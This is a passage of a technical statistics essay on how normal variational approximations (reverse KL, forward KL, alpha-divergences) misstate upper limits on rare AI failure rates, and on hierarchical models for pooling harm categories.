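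With a flat prior and no failures in $n$ trials, the posterior is close to the exponential density $n e^{-n\theta}$, which is the gamma density with shape $a=1$. In general, $a$ is the number of failures plus the first parameter of the beta prior. Writing $y=\ln\theta$ turns the gamma density into

$$p(y)\;\propto\; e^{\,a y-n e^{y}} .$$

Bui (2024), in *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference*, derives the best normal fits to this density in closed form. For a normal $q$ with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average of $e^y$ is $e^{m+s^2/2}$, so the reverse KL is

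$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\tfrac12\ln s^2-a\,m+n\,e^{\,m+s^2/2}+\text{constant}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $n e^{m+s^2/2}=a$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero gives $n e^{m+s^2/2}=1/s^2$. Together they give

$$s^2=\frac1a,\qquad m=\ln\frac an-\frac1{2a}.$$

For $a=1$, the fit to the log rate has mean $-\ln n-0.5$ and variance 1. Forward KL instead matches the posterior mean and variance of $y$, which are $-\ln n-0.577$ and $\pi^2/6\approx1.645$. A fit with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ gives an upper limit on the rate of $e^{m+zs}$, where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% and 3.090 for 99.9%. The 95% value of $z$ matches $\pi^2/6$ to three decimals by coincidence.

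Fitting the normal curve to the rate itself is simpler. The exponential posterior has mean $1/n$ and standard deviation $1/n$, and minimizing forward KL matches both, which puts the limit at $(1+z)/n$. Reverse KL has no solution on this scale because every normal curve puts some probability on negative rates, where the posterior is zero, and this makes the divergence infinite. A divergence halfway between the two has a solution because its penalty for putting probability there is finite.

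These are the resulting upper limits, in units of $1/n$:

| Normal curve fitted to | Divergence | 95% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (exact posterior) | | 3.00 | 6.91 |
| Log rate | Reverse KL | 3.14 | 13.3 |
| Log rate | $\alpha=0.5$ | 3.7 | 19 |
| Log rate | Forward KL | 4.63 | about 30 |
| Rate | $\alpha=0.5$ | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Rate | Forward KL | 2.64 | 4.09 |

The mode-seeking fit to the log rate gives a nearly correct 95% upper limit. The limit from the mass-covering fit is 55% too high when fitted on the log scale and 12% too low when fitted on the rate scale. The gap from the exact posterior widens further into the tail. Under the exact posterior, the 99.9% limit from the mass-covering fit to the rate has a 1.7% chance of being too low, 17 times the stated 0.1%.

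The errors go in opposite directions because the posterior is skewed to the right on the rate scale and to the left on the log scale. On the rate scale, it has a hard edge at zero and a long tail of high rates. A symmetric curve with the same variance puts some of its probability on negative rates and too little in the upper tail. On the log scale, the long tail runs towards minus infinity, because the data fit a rate of one in a billion about as well as one in a trillion. The factor $e^{-n e^y}$ cuts off high rates sharply. Forward KL widens the curve to cover the very small rates, which are of no practical concern. Because the curve is symmetric, it widens equally towards high rates, which makes the approximation more cautious than the posterior.

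Reverse KL does well at the 95% level partly by luck, because its fitted limit crosses the exact one near the 93% level. The fitted limit is about 5% too low at the 90% level and 35% too high at the 99% level.

The choice of approximation changes how many trials an evaluator must run. Suppose a release rule requires the 99.9% upper limit on the failure rate to be at most one in 10,000. Under the exact posterior, a system meets this rule after about 69,000 trials without a failure. It needs 133,000 under the reverse-KL fit to the log rate and nearly 300,000 under the forward-KL fit to the log rate, but only 41,000 under the forward-KL fit to the rate.

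### Smaller shapes and other normal fits

The Jeffreys prior lowers the shape to $a=0.5$, which makes the posterior more skewed. The exact 95% and 99.9% limits are 1.92 and 5.41, in units of $1/n$. Reverse KL on the log scale gives 1.88 and 14.5, and forward KL gives 5.4 and 134. When $a$ is small, the variance of the log rate grows like $1/a^2$, but reverse KL sets it to $1/a$. Bui also notes that matching the moments gives a large variance at small shapes. A prior that lowers the exact limit can therefore raise the approximate one. With forward KL, the Jeffreys prior raises the 99.9% limit from 30 to 134.

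The Laplace approximation centres a normal curve on the posterior's peak and matches the curvature there. On the log scale, it has the same variance as the reverse-KL fit but a higher centre, $\ln(a/n)$. With a flat prior and no failures, its 95% and 99.9% limits are 5.2 and 22. Bui also compares a log-normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the rate. Its limits are 2.8, which is a little too low, and 9.3, which is a third too high.

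### A change of scale changes the family

The KL and alpha-divergences between two distributions are the same whether the analyst writes the rate as $\theta$ or $\ln\theta$. The change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in the ratio $p/q$. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, state that these divergences are unchanged by any smooth, invertible transformation.

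The choice of scale determines which curves are available for the approximation. A normal curve for $\ln\theta$ is a log-normal curve for $\theta$, which has a different shape from any normal curve. Analysts often leave this choice to their software. Kucukelbir, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference*, describe a method, built into the Stan modelling language, that first transforms every restricted unknown so that it can take any real value and then fits a normal curve on that scale. The usual transformation is the logarithm for a positive quantity and the log-odds for a probability. For small probabilities, the two are practically the same.

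Kucukelbir and colleagues tested how much the choice of transformation matters by approximating gamma distributions under two transformations, $\ln\theta$ and $\ln(e^{\theta}-1)$. The second behaves like $\ln\theta$ near zero and like $\theta$ for large values. Using it instead of $\ln\theta$ cut the reverse KL divergence from 0.081 to 0.016 for a gamma with shape 1 and mean one half, and elevenfold for a gamma with shape 10 and mean 1.

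An evaluator of rare failures would get none of this benefit by copying the formula. When $\theta$ is around one in 10,000, $e^{\theta}-1$ is almost exactly $\theta$, so the second stretch is just the logarithm again. The rate has to be multiplied by the number of trials first. With a flat prior and no failures, the posterior of $\ln(e^{n\theta}-1)$ is then a standard logistic distribution, a symmetric bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than a normal. Fitting a normal to it gives these limits, again in units of $1/n$:

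| Normal curve fitted to $\ln(e^{n\theta}-1)$ | 95% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3.00 | 6.91 |
| Reverse KL | 2.93 | 5.41 |
| Forward KL | 3.03 | 5.61 |

On this scale the choice of divergence hardly matters. Both fits are within about 2% of the exact 95% limit and about a fifth below the exact 99.9% limit. Changing the scale affected the limits far more than changing alpha from 0 to 1.

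A normal fit to a single unknown is always exact on some scale. As Kucukelbir and colleagues point out, the analyst can find that scale by converting each value to its cumulative probability under the posterior and then to the corresponding point on a standard normal. But an analyst who had those cumulative probabilities could read the upper limit directly from them. For a complicated model, the best available substitute is a simpler case with a known answer, such as the zero-failure posterior above.

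### Power-law tails

A change of scale can correct a lopsided posterior, but a normal approximation can still have the wrong tail. The log density of a normal curve falls with the square of the distance from the centre, while a power-law density falls only as a fixed power of the distance. Far enough out, a normal curve lies below any power law, whatever its mean and variance, so no alpha can make the two tails agree.

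Such tails can arise after a perfectly ordinary test. Suppose an automated judge notices each failure with an unknown probability $d$, and the evaluator's prior for $d$ rises in proportion to $d$, so that it averages two thirds. With a flat prior on the failure rate and no failures noticed in $n$ trials, averaging over $d$ gives

$$P\!\left(\theta>\frac un\right)=\frac{1-e^{-u}}{u}\approx\frac1u .$$

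This holds as long as $n$ is large enough for $u/n$ to stay well below 1. The evaluator cannot rule out that the judge is nearly blind, and the rate could then be very high. In units of $1/n$, the limits are:

| Fit to the log rate | 95% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 20 | 1,000 |
| Reverse KL | 19 | about 170 |
| Forward KL | 22 | about 230 |

All three roughly agree at 95%. At 99.9%, even the mass-covering fit is more than four times too low, although the same fit was four times too high when the judge was perfect. Forward KL on the log scale therefore doesn't always err on the side of caution.

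Plummer (2025), in *From Tail Universality to Bernstein-von Mises*, proves a general version of this for forward KL. If one bound limits the tails of every distribution in the family, and the target's tail eventually exceeds that bound, the divergence of the best fit stays above some fixed positive number. The proof uses the event that the unknown exceeds a threshold. When the threshold is high enough, the target gives this event more probability than any member of the family can, and forward KL is at least as large as the mismatch on that one event. The result applies even to mixtures of infinitely many normal curves if their spread is bounded. Plummer also shows that the gap disappears once the components have tails as heavy as the target's.

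In the example with the imperfect judge, a logistic distribution for the log rate, centred at $-\ln n$ with scale 1, approximates the posterior well. It gives $P(\theta>u/n)=1/(1+u)$, so the upper limits on $u$ are 19 at 95% and 999 at 99.9%. This curve was picked by eye, but it shows that a two-parameter family can contain a good approximation even when the normal family does not.

Heavier tails are not automatically safer, though. For the original zero-failure posterior, suppose the normal curve of the reverse-KL fit is replaced with a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale. The 99.9% limit then rises from 13.3 to about 220, while the exact value is 6.9. The rise is this large because a Student-t has power-law tails, which are extremely heavy on the log scale.

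More flexible families can partly fit their tail shape to the posterior. *Fisher meets Feynman* (2025) builds the approximation by multiplying several simple densities.

*Fisher meets Feynman* tested these products on two-dimensional targets. They had a much lower forward KL than a normal fit, and on the heavy-tailed targets they also did better than a normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution with a learned transformation. A flow's fit also depends on its starting distribution. On a target with several heavy-tailed peaks, *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) reports an average forward KL of 1.92 for a flow that starts from one normal distribution and 0.33 for one that starts from a mixture of normals. A third flow, which adjusts the tail of each component separately, matched the target best but still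 missed part of one tail. All of these targets were artificial, with known densities.

### When the divergence is infinite

Some divergences are infinite for every normal approximation to a heavy-tailed posterior, so they cannot be used to choose among those approximations. The alpha-divergence, which depends on the integral of $p^{\alpha}q^{1-\alpha}$, has this problem when $\alpha$ is above 1. The exponent on $q$ is then negative, and for a normal approximation $q$ with variance $s^2$, the factor $q^{1-\alpha}$ grows like $e^{(\alpha-1)\theta^2/(2s^2)}$. A Student-t posterior $p$ shrinks only as a power of $\theta$, which is too slow to offset that growth, so the integral is infinite for every mean and variance of $q$.

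At $\alpha=1$, the divergence is the forward KL, which for a normal $q$ includes the target's average squared distance from the centre of $q$. This average is finite for a Student-t target with more than two degrees of freedom and infinite otherwise. For $\alpha$ below 1 the divergence is always finite, and so is reverse KL, because a normal $q$ gives almost no weight to the region where the two tails differ.

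The zero-failure posterior has this problem even though it involves no power law in the rate. On the rate scale its tail falls like $e^{-n\theta}$, and on the log scale its lower tail falls like $e^{y}$. Both fall more slowly than the tail of any normal curve, so every alpha-divergence with alpha above 1 is infinite for every normal fit on either scale. On the log scale, the harmless rates near zero are again the cause.

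### Small divergences with large errors

A small divergence is not much reassurance either. Huggins and colleagues give pairs of distributions that have a small divergence between them but very different means or variances. In one pair, the approximation is a standard normal, with variance 1, and the posterior is a Student-t with slightly more than two degrees of freedom. As the degrees of freedom fall towards two, the posterior's variance grows without limit, yet the reverse KL stays below 0.12.

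Heavy tails move a 95% limit less than the variance suggests. A t distribution with two degrees of freedom has infinite variance, but its 95% point is 2.9, compared with 1.6 for the normal. Its 99.9% point is 22, compared with 3.1 for the normal.

Their second example shows that the errors can be large even with $\alpha=2$, which many analysts would expect to be safe because it penalizes omissions so heavily. The posterior is a Weibull distribution with shape $k$, and the approximation is a Weibull with half that shape. The order-2 divergence is below 0.4, but the approximation is far too wide this time, and as $k$ approaches zero, the errors in its mean and variance grow without limit relative to the posterior's own variance.

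A Weibull with $k=1$ is the exponential distribution, so the same pair can describe a test without failures. The approximation then gives a 95% limit of 9.0 and a 99.9% limit of 48, against exact values of 3.0 and 6.9. The divergence is 0.39. Reducing $k$ is equivalent to raising both quantities to the same power. This change of scale leaves the divergence at 0.39, but the means and variances grow further apart as $k$ falls.

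Exchanging the two distributions reverses the direction of the error. If the posterior is the wider Weibull and the approximation is the exponential, the reverse KL is 0.29 and the 95% limit is a third of what it should be. Huggins and colleagues note that the reverse KL of real variational fits can easily range from 1 to nearly 500, so an analyst would probably consider 0.29 very good. These pairs show that the limit can be badly wrong even when the divergence is small, but they are not best fits from a standard family. Huggins and colleagues also derive error bounds that use additional information about the tails.

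Errors at the lower end of the posterior are just as easy to miss. Xu, He and Moka (2026) prove in *Beyond Global Divergences* that the reverse KL of a sequence of approximations can shrink to zero while the probability close to a chosen value keeps falling at the wrong rate. The log-normal fits above have an error of this kind near zero. After a test without failures, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.1% that the rate is below $0.001/n$. The reverse-KL fit gives less than one in ten billion and the forward-KL fit about four in ten million, so neither is useful for judging whether a system is practically free of the fault.

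### More trials do not make the posterior normal

Statisticians often justify normal approximations by the amount of data because, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal curve as data accumulate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). Several results extend this reasoning to variational inference. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (2019) proves that factorized reverse-KL fits become normal and settle on the best parameter value even if the model is wrong, although they remain too concentrated when the parameters are correlated. Jaiswal, Rao and Honnappa (2019), in *Asymptotic Consistency of α-Rényi-Approximate Posteriors*, prove that fits with $\alpha$ above 1 settle on the true value.

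Both rely on local asymptotic normality, the assumption that with enough data the log likelihood near the true value is approximately a downward parabola. After a test without failures, the log likelihood is $-n\theta$, a straight line with its highest point at the edge of the allowed range. More trials without failures make the line steeper, but it stays straight. Every limit in the zero-failure tables is a fixed number divided by $n$, so it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and the fit is consistent. But its relative error stays the same, so a fit whose limit is 55% above the exact limit after 1,000 trials is still 55% above it after a billion.

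*The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) covers the case where the true parameter value lies on the boundary of the allowed range. The limiting posterior then has both gamma and normal components, and their form depends on how the prior behaves near the boundary.

A real system may well have a small positive failure rate, in which case failures eventually appear. The number of failures, rather than the number of trials, determines how close the posterior is to normal. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that the error of the estimated coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of events, even when the data set is vastly larger. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends this result to nonlinear models. The theory assumes that the number of events grows without limit, as *Distributed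 Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2023) states, so it is of little use to an evaluator who has observed no failures.

The gamma posterior shows how quickly the fits improve. With a flat prior, the approximate 99.9% limits are these multiples of the exact one:

| Failures seen | Rate, forward KL | Log rate, reverse KL | Log rate, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 1.93 | 4.28 |
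| 5 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With 100 failures, any of these choices would be accurate enough. Examples in teaching material tend to use counts large enough for this to be true. *Introducing Variational Inference in Statistics and Data Science Curriculum* (2023) fits a log-normal to a gamma posterior with shape 792 and presents the fit as an example of good performance. At that shape, the 99.9% limit from the reverse-KL fit is within about 0.2% of the exact value.

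### Guarantees for symmetric posteriors

Other results assume symmetry instead of a large sample. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference in the Presence of Even and Elliptical Symmetry* (Margossian, Rankin and Saul, 2025) considers posteriors with a single peak and elliptical contours, including heavy-tailed ones such as the Student-t. If the approximating family has the same kind of symmetry, then under mild conditions minimizing any alpha-divergence from reverse to forward KL recovers the posterior's mean, even if the tails of the two distributions differ. A family that allows correlations also recovers the correlation matrix.

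The guarantee ensures that the fitted covariance matrix is correct only up to a multiplying factor, which can be arbitrarily large or small. When the three researchers fitted normal distributions to a Student-t distribution, every divergence gave the same mean and correlations but a different variance. An upper limit on the failure rate depends on the width of the approximation, so calculating one requires this factor.

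Posteriors for rare failures also usually lack the symmetry that the guarantee requires. The exponential posterior has a skewness of 2 on the rate scale and −1.1 on the log scale, compared with 0 for a symmetric distribution. In the paper's example of a Laplace distribution fitted to a skewed normal curve, the error in the mean grew with the skewness under every divergence, though by different amounts. For a single rate with no failures and a flat prior, the scale $\ln(e^{n\theta}-1)$ makes the posterior symmetric, so the guarantee applies. Both KL fits then give the exact median, $0.69/n$, but their 99.9% limits are still about a fifth too low.

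## Pooling harm categories in a hierarchical model

Evaluators usually test for several kinds of harm and have very little data on some of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports how often attacks succeed in each harm category, but several subcategories have fewer than ten original prompts, each expanded into about 600 variants. If an evaluator analyses every category separately, 100 trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3%, however safe the other categories look. Combining all the counts into one rate gives a much lower limit but hides any category that is worse than the rest. A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two that gives each category its own rate and estimates how much the rates differ.

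### The model

Suppose category $j$ has $k_j$ failures in $n_j$ trials. The usual model is

$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,\theta_j),\qquad \ln\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}=b_j,\qquad b_j\sim \text{Normal}(m,\,t^2).$$

The effect $b_j$ is the log-odds of failure in category $j$, which is close to the logarithm of the failure rate when failures are rare. The mean $m$ sets the median rate across categories, and the spread $t$ sets how much the rates vary around that median. With $t=0.5$, 95% of categories have rates within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and with $t=2$ the factor rises to 50. Both $m$ and $t$ need priors, typically a normal distribution for $m$ and a half-normal (the right half of a normal curve centred at zero) for $t$. The same equations apply if $j$ stands for a deployment, such as one customer's use of the system.

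Medical statisticians use this model to combine small trials. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018) calls it the binomial-normal hierarchical model and recommends weakly informative priors when some trials have few or no events. In AI evaluation, Luettgau and colleagues fit it to scores from different domains. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fits a larger version to 20,812 attack attempts, with separate effects for the risk domain, the instruction template and the target model. According to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, such models are still largely absent from AI evaluation practice.

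Results from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggest how large $t$ can be. With ordinary prompts, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, a difference of 2.8 in log-odds. A difference of that size is typical for five to twelve categories if $t$ is between 0.85 and 1.2, ignoring sampling error. With jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a system's safeguards, the rates ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%, which implies a $t$ of around 0.2. An evaluator therefore can't safely use a $t$ estimated from one kind of test for another kind.

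### How a category borrows information

Given $m$ and $t$, the posterior for a category without failures is the normal curve for its log rate multiplied by the likelihood $e^{-n\theta}$. The normal curve plays the part of the prior, but the other categories have determined where it sits and how wide it is. If the median rate is one in 1,000, the 95% upper limits, in failures per 1,000 trials, are:

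| | Untested | 100 trials, no failures | 1,000 trials, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis, flat prior | 950 | 29 | 3.0 |
| Pooled, $t=0.5$ | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Pooled, $t=1$ | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Pooled, $t=2$ | 27 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

After 1,000 trials, pooling roughly halves the limit, and the value of $t$ hardly matters. After 100 trials, pooling lowers the limit by a factor of 4 to 13, depending on $t$. The limit for a category with no trials is based only on the population, and it varies twelvefold with $t$.

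These limits are right on average over categories from the population, but they can be badly wrong for an unusual one. A category with a failure rate of 1 in 100, ten times the median, has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100 trials, in which case every pooled limit in the middle column is too low. With $t=1$, only about 1% of categories have a failure rate at least that high. An evaluator with a specific reason to expect more failures in one category, such as a harm that the safety training left out, should not pool it with the others on equal terms.

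Pooling also pulls in estimates based on a few failures. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) covers about a hundred models of computer hard drive, whose failure rates differ by more than a factor of ten. It gives each drive model a multiplier on a common failure curve. If a drive model has $D$ failures where the common curve predicts $M$, and nothing else sets it apart beforehand, its estimated multiplier is

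$$\frac{1.32+D}{1.32+M},$$

where 1.32 is the fitted precision of the population of multipliers. A drive model with two failures where one was expected gets 1.43 instead of 2, while one with 200 failures where 100 were expected gets 1.99. By the same formula, no failures where one was expected would give 0.57 instead of zero. On held-out years, this method forecast failures far better than a single rate for all drives.

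### A category nobody has tested

After release, users will find categories of harm that the evaluator never tested. For such a category, the model predicts an effect from the normal distribution with mean $m$ and spread $t$, so the prediction depends heavily on $t$ and on how uncertain $t$ is.

Suppose $m$ is known, and the data leave $t$ equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The 99th percentile of the new category's rate is the value that it exceeds with probability 1%. At $t=0.5$, a rate far above the median is practically impossible, so nearly all of that 1% must come from $t=2$. As $t=2$ has only half the probability, the rate must exceed the percentile 2% of the time when $t=2$. The corresponding point on a standard normal curve is 2.054, and $e^{2\times2.054}\approx61$. The 99th percentile is therefore 61 times the median rate. Approximations to the posterior of $t$ give very different answers:

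| What the fit does with $t$ | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| Keeps both values (exact) | 61 |
| Keeps only $t=0.5$ | 3.2 |
| Settles on $t=1$ | 10 |
| Keeps only $t=2$ | 105 |
| Normal curve for $\ln t$, forward KL | about 110 |

A reverse-KL fit with a single normal curve for $\ln t$ would concentrate near one of the two values, so its estimate of this percentile would be either 19 times too low or 1.7 times too high. The forward-KL estimate is too high here because its curve also covers values of $t$ well above 2. At the 95th percentile it gives about 10, below the exact 13. Large values of $t$ matter even when they are unlikely. If $t=2$ had a probability of 10%, the 99th percentile would be 13 times the median, more than if $t$ were certainly 1.

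More trials in the same categories do little to improve the estimate of $t$, because its precision is limited by the number of categories. Even if an evaluator knew the exact rates of ten categories, the standard error of $t$ would be about a quarter of $t$. If no category has had a failure, the data limit the overall level of the rates but provide almost no information about their spread, so the prediction depends largely on the prior on $t$.

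*Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) recommends half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 or 1.0 for the spread of log odds ratios between trials. If an evaluator used these priors for harm categories, knew $m$ and had no data on $t$, the 99th percentile for a new category would be 4.4 times the median with a scale of 0.5 and 20 times the median with a scale of 1.0.

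Luettgau and colleagues use a much tighter half-normal prior, with a scale of 0.1. In their example, a model answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. From these two results alone, the most likely $t$ is about 1.3, but the prior lowers the most probable value to about 0.35. The prior has little effect on the estimates for these two domains, which have 1,257 and 6,768 responses. For a third domain, though, the 99th percentile of the odds would be only 2.3 times the median with $t=0.35$, compared with about 20 times with $t=1.3$. The example wasn't meant to predict new domains, and an evaluator doing so would need a wider prior.

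The assumed shape of the population matters too. The hard-drive formula implies a gamma distribution for the multipliers. With a precision of 1.32, the logarithms of the multipliers have a standard deviation of 1.05, and the 99th percentile of the multipliers is 5.3 times their median. In a log-normal population with the same standard deviation on the log scale, it would be 11.6 times the median. Data on a dozen categories could hardly distinguish the two distributions.

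### The funnel and two ways to write the model

An approximation can also go wrong because $t$ and the effects depend on each other. Every effect must lie close to $m$ when $t$ is small, but an effect that the data barely constrain can lie almost anywhere when $t$ is large. A plot of such an effect against $\ln t$ therefore looks like a funnel that widens as $t$ grows. A factorized approximation cannot reproduce this shape because it gives the effect the same spread at every $t$.

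The two-value example shows this effect once it includes an untested category's effect as an unknown. Let $q$ put any weights on the two values of $t$ and give the category's effect an independent normal distribution. Minimizing reverse KL then sets the effect's variance to one over the average of $1/t^2$, which the small value of $t$ dominates. The best fit puts 67% of the weight on $t=0.5$ and gives the effect a standard deviation of 0.60, so the 99th percentile is only 4.1 times the median. Forward KL matches the exact weights and effect variance, but its normal distribution lacks the exact distribution's long tail, so its 99th percentile is 30 times the median, half the correct value.

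Writing the model differently removes this error. The version above, in which the unknowns are the effects $b_j$ themselves, is called centred. The non-centred version replaces each effect with

$$b_j=m+t\,z_j,\qquad z_j\sim\text{Normal}(0,1),$$

and treats the $z_j$ as the unknowns. For an untested category, $z_j$ and $t$ are independent, so the factorized fit in the example is exact, and both KLs give 61. An evaluator can also leave the untested category out of the fit, draw values of $t$ from $q$, and then draw an effect for each one. The result is then as good as the fit's distribution for $t$.

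The non-centred version can be worse for a category with many failures. The data then determine $b_j$ closely, and since $z_j=(b_j-m)/t$, a larger $t$ requires a $z_j$ closer to zero. This is the same kind of dependence that non-centring removes for untested categories. Luettgau and colleagues recommend non-centring because it often makes MCMC more efficient, but in their example, which has thousands of responses per domain, they apply it only to the overall mean and leave the domain effects centred.

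There are also versions in between. Tan and Nott (2012), in *Variational Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models Using Partially Noncentered Parametrizations*, subtract a fraction $w$ of the mean from each effect, so that $w=0$ is centred and $w=1$ is non-centred. For event counts with a single effect per group, their rule becomes

$$w=\frac{1}{1+k_j t^2}.$$

With no failures, $w$ is 1. With 100 failures and $t=1$, it is 0.01. Their version subtracts the mean but does not divide by $t$, so it reduces the dependence between the effects and $m$ but does not remove the funnel.

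### What happened to the spread in real fits

In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) compared the two versions on the eight-schools data, a standard small example for hierarchical models. Eight schools each measured how much a coaching programme raised their pupils' scores on a verbal test. The estimated effects ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference between schools to quite large differences. The researchers fitted a factorized normal approximation by minimizing reverse KL divergence and compared it with a long MCMC run.

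The centred fit overstated both $t$ and the uncertainty of all eight school effects. The posterior density is highest at $t=0$, in the neck of the funnel, but reverse KL favours a wide $q$, which keeps the fit out of the neck. Each effect is less certain when $t$ is larger, so overestimating $t$ also overstates the uncertainty of the effects. For the first school, whose standard error is 15 points, the standard deviation of the effect given the overall mean is 4.7 points at $t=5$ and 8.3 at $t=10$.

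The Pareto k-hat is a diagnostic computed from the largest ratios of $p$ to $q$. Yao and colleagues consider a fit unreliable when its k-hat is above 0.7, and the centred fit had a k-hat of 1.00. The non-centred fit had a k-hat of 0.64 and was much closer to the MCMC result, but it underestimated $t$. The researchers found the same two biases on average when they repeated the fits on 1,000 simulated data sets with known $t$.

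For rare harms, understating $t$ is more serious than overstating it, because it lowers the predicted limit for an untested category and makes the estimate less cautious. The diagnostic favours the fit that still understates $t$. An evaluator could run both versions and treat a large difference in $t$ as a warning, though the exact value may not lie between them.

The uncertainty of $t$ can be wrong even when its average is right. Tan and Nott simulated 100 data sets of low counts, averaging about half an event per observation, and 100 data sets of yes-or-no outcomes. They fitted each with several versions of the model:

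| | Mean of $t$, variational | Mean of $t$, MCMC | Standard deviation of $t$, variational | Standard deviation of $t$, MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low counts | 0.48–0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.11 |
| Yes or no | 1.18–1.24 | 1.24 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.32 |

All versions came close to the MCMC average but gave $t$ less than half the correct standard deviation, as expected if the funnel remains. For the yes-or-no data, the smaller standard deviation would lower the 99th percentile for a new group from roughly 27 times the median to 19 times.

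With the low-count data, even MCMC gave an average of 0.50 for $t$, when the true value was 0.1. There were so few events that the prior on $t$ dominated, and no approximation could fix that. Tan and Nott warn that results can be sensitive to this prior when many counts are close to zero, as is usual with rare harms.

The variational approximations did better in their analysis of seizure counts from 59 epilepsy patients, who had many more events. In a model with one effect per patient, the standard deviation of $t$ was 0.05 under every variational version and 0.06 under MCMC. Here the centred version was better than the non-centred one. For the intercept, MCMC gave a standard deviation of 0.27, the centred fit 0.24 and the non-centred fit only 0.11.

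### Does the order of divergences hold?

For normal posteriors, a higher alpha never lowers a fitted variance, so an evaluator who wants a more cautious limit can at least be sure which way to move. Margossian and colleagues tested whether this order survives on six targets, five of them not normal. "Order of variances" below refers to the individual parameters, and "order of entropies" to the overall spread of $q$:

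| Target | Unknowns | Order of variances | Order of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 10 | held | held |
| Rosenbrock, a crescent-shaped density | 2 | held | held |
| Eight schools | 10 | failed | held |
| German credit, a logistic regression | 25 | held | held |
| Radon levels in Minnesota homes | 91 | failed | held |
| Stochastic volatility, a time series | 103 | failed | held |

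For the eight schools model, the variances of most parameters were out of order. Margossian and colleagues say that the order is more likely to fail with many unknowns, but it held for the credit model with 25 unknowns and failed for eight schools with 10. Their table fits a different pattern better, since the order failed for exactly the three targets in which a large set of unknowns, like the rates for harm categories, shares a spread that the model also has to estimate. Six targets are too few to establish this pattern, but they give an evaluator with a hierarchical model little reason to rely on the order.

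The order of entropies is not much help here, because the entropy of a factorized normal fit is a constant plus the sum of the logarithms of all the standard deviations. It can rise with alpha while the standard deviation of $t$ falls. Margossian and colleagues also had no reliable exact entropies, so they could show that the fits were in the predicted order but not which fit's entropy was closest to the exact value.

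Margossian and colleagues tested few values of alpha. They ran $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$ only on targets with fewer than ten unknowns, because the optimizer was stable only on those, even with 10,000 draws at each of 1,000 steps. Only the Rosenbrock density strictly meets that limit, since the normal target and eight schools have ten unknowns each, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy. For the credit, radon and volatility models, they compared reverse KL, forward KL and one score-based divergence. They obtained the forward-KL fit by copying the means and variances from a long MCMC run, but an evaluator who already had a successful MCMC run would have no reason to make this fit.

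### Coverage compared with MCMC

Other studies have checked how often variational intervals contain the true value, nearly always using reverse KL. Komodromos, Evangelou and Filippi (2024), in *Logistic Variational Bayes Revisited*, simulated logistic regressions with 1,000 observations and 25 coefficients. The median results for 95% intervals were:

| Method | Coverage | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
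| MCMC | 95% | 2.66 | 11 minutes |
| Normal fit with correlations | 95% | 2.65 | 10 seconds |
| Factorized normal fit | 91% | 2.44 | 12 seconds |
| Pólya-Gamma bound, with or without correlations | 72% | 1.66–1.67 | under 1 second |

The Pólya-Gamma method replaces part of the objective with a bound that is easier to compute, which amounts to adding an extra unknown for every observation and treating these unknowns as independent of the coefficients. This reduced coverage far more than ignoring the correlations between coefficients did. An evaluator should therefore check both the objective their software optimizes and the variational family it fits. The simulated model had a fixed prior on its coefficients, so the simulation doesn't show how well any of these methods would estimate $t$.

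Results for count data are mixed. *Variational Inference for Sparse Poisson Regression* (2023) found that variational intervals for the coefficients had nearly the same coverage as MCMC intervals, usually close to 95%. *Bayesian Computation for Log-Gaussian Cox Processes* (2017) models the positions of events in space. Its variational fit to brain scans of multiple sclerosis patients overstated the uncertainty of the underlying rates.

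Medical meta-analysis gives better evidence on estimating a spread from a few groups, though mostly without variational methods. In simulations by Friede and colleagues, Bayesian intervals with weakly informative priors on the spread contained the true treatment effect more often than their stated level in a range of scenarios, while intervals from normal approximations often contained it much less often than stated. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (2018) found that most real meta-analyses in its sample combined only two studies. When the studies differed, normal approximations mostly gave coverage below the stated level. Bayesian methods did better except in some cases where the differences were very large, but according to the paper, intervals with adequate coverage can be too wide to support a conclusion. These results concern the average effect, whereas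 a prediction for a new group requires the spread itself and so depends even more on the prior.

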